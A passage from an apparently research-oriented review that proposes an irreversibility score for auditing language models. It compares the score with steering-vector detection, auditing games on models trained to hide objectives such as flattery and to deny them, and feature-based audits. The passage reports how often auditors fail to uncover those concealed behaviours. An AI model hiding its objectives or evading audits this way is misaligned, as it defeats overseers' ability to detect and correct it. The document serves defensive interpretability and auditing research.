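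Sen Sharma and colleagues needed pairs of prompts with known, different tasks to find the 122 heads. An irreversibility score doesn't require such pairs, so it could in principle help researchers choose components to examine even when nobody knows what the goal might be.

### Detecting injected steering vectors

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven language models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training, up from 7.9% before the training, and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. It had no false positives.

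Their theory of why detection is possible shows what an irreversibility test leaves out. If ordinary variation between prompts is Gaussian with covariance Σ, the detectability of a vector v at strength α depends on

α √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

which is the size of the shift in standard deviations. In the one-variable example above, the shift is three standard deviations, so a detector that knows the direction and the normal average could often recognise the steering from one reading. An irreversibility test would find nothing in a recording of any length.

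In tests on one model, the trained detectors worked for steering vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those produced by the method used in training, but missed almost all vectors from methods that gave very different directions. Irreversibility does not depend on a familiar direction, so it could complement these detectors when the steering is unfamiliar and changes with the model's state, but not when an unfamiliar vector stays constant.

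Detecting steering also did not help the models resist it. On factual questions, vectors that pushed towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often in the trained models than in the originals, so a model's ability to report an influence is a poor guide to how much that influence affects its behaviour.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

The closest tests to the proposal's intended use are auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and measure how often an investigator finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess it. An AI agent that was allowed ten guesses identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The most effective additional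 tool used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Tools that read or alter activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger training against confession. One tool, which steered the target towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3%, because the targets often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed false leads. An irreversibility score would carry the same risk, because it would give an investigator many leads without describing any of them.

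A vague lead is sometimes enough to find a hidden behaviour. Using chat alone, the investigator found one set of models' scepticism of AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoder features related to AI governance, it could choose relevant questions and found the scepticism in eight. But those features had readable labels, which an irreversible direction would lack.

Verbal descriptions of activations can help identify a goal. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an investigator had to find the single motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The descriptions can be wrong, however. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and steered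 the model with the difference, but the steering worked only about half the time.

The method also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. An irreversibility score might help researchers choose which activations to describe. Entropy production is an average of log ratios, one from each step, so a researcher could start with the steps that a model of the known features explains worst. This is a conjecture, and those steps might be ordinary changes of topic.

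*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) presents the most direct competing method, because it also searches the part of the activations that known features don't explain. The researchers planted three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in each of two models. They subtracted what a dictionary of reference features could explain, trained a sparse autoencoder on the remainder, and ranked its features by how much more active they were on prompts related to the objective than on control prompts. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs.

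An irreversibility score has little room to improve on that result, but the ranking depended on prompts that brought out the objective. Without such prompts, a researcher could rank the same features by how much unexplained irreversibility each accounts for and check where the planted objectives rank. If they ranked near the top, the score would be useful when nobody knows which prompts to use, but if they were scattered at random, there would be little reason to pursue the proposal for this purpose.

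A method that succeeds on planted behaviours would still need to be confirmed on behaviours that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results on planted behaviours can vary greatly with the training method, and that it is unclear whether they apply to behaviours that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training tends to change a small, easily interpreted part of a model's activations. A goal that emerged gradually in ordinary training might be spread over many more directions, with a weaker signal in each.
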